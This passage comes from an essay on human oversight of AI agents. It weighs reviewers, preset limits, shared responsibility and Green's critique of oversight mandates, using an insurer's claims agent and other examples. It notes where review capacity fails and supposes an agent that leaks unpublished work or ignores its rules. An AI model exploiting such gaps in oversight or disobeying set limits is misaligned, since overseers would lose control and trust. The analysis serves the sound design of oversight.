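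The plan also depends on sending few cases to the overseers. If a storm triples the number of larger payments, those alone will fill all 30 hours. The insurer then has to slow the agents down or add reviewers, because cutting each review to three minutes would recreate the original problem. The overseers also couldn't review refusals. If 3 per cent of actions were refusals, ten minutes on each would take 100 hours a day. The insurer therefore has to keep paying claims staff whom it may have hoped to replace.

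### Should limits replace overseers?

Much of the improvement in the insurer's arrangement comes from limits, so perhaps a company should focus on them and worry less about overseers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the most developed argument for limits, using the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. She saves little time if she approves every reply, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished work.

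The paper proposes that the overseer decide in advance which rules and values the agent must follow and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. A human secretary would absorb many of these expectations by working in the group, but an agent needs them spelled out. Limits also apply even when the overseer is tired, and however fast the agent works. Many companies already restrict their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

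This is a strong case for setting limits first, but the paper presents them as a complement to live review. People may choose the wrong rules or fail to inspect the results, the software may implement the rules badly, and the agent may not comply. Whoever sets the limits can also have a conflict of interest. For example, a head of claims with a speed target would probably choose a payment limit above $3,000.

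The paper also proposes holding the person who sets the limits answerable for the consequences, regardless of fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for the group leader, who chose the rules herself. But an overseer whose employer dictated the rules would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they had little control over.

### One name or many?

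Another objection is that nobody could do the whole job alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight often has to extend across people, layers of management and organisations. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to order retraining. The radiologist cannot see the long-term trend, and the designer may not be able to read a scan. Naming one of them as the overseer would leave most of the risk with someone who can't control it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

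Gaube and colleagues are right about how much one person can do, but sharing responsibility also has dangers. Two examiners, a judge and a guardianship company all had some responsibility for Zbiegniewicz, and she still spent winters without heat. Gaube and colleagues accept that an organisation must allocate each task explicitly. The insurer could therefore name several people. The overseers would be responsible for the samples and pauses, an engineer for enforcing the payment limit, and the claims director for providing enough staff. After a bad decision, an investigator could find out which task had failed, and the overseer would not have to answer for the director's budget.

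### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. The requirement also does harm, because a government agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the check fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

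His argument has become more pressing since then. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and several state bills.

Green's argument also applies to well-designed oversight. A welfare agency might want an agent to cut off benefits under a harsh rule that misclassifies many seasonal workers. Without overseers, public opposition might stop the project. With independent overseers, published catch rates and a complaints line, the agency can present the project as responsible. The overseers may catch every departure from the rule while thousands of people lose benefits because the agent followed the rule correctly.

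Planted tests can provide the evidence that Green thinks an agency should have to produce before it relies on human oversight. If the overseers catch only one planted error in seven, the agency can hardly call them a safeguard. But no test of the overseers can show whether the agency should use the agent at all. Green would require the agency to justify that decision and submit it to public review before adopting the system. The agency should also test the overseers before it signs a contract, because once it has paid for the agent, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
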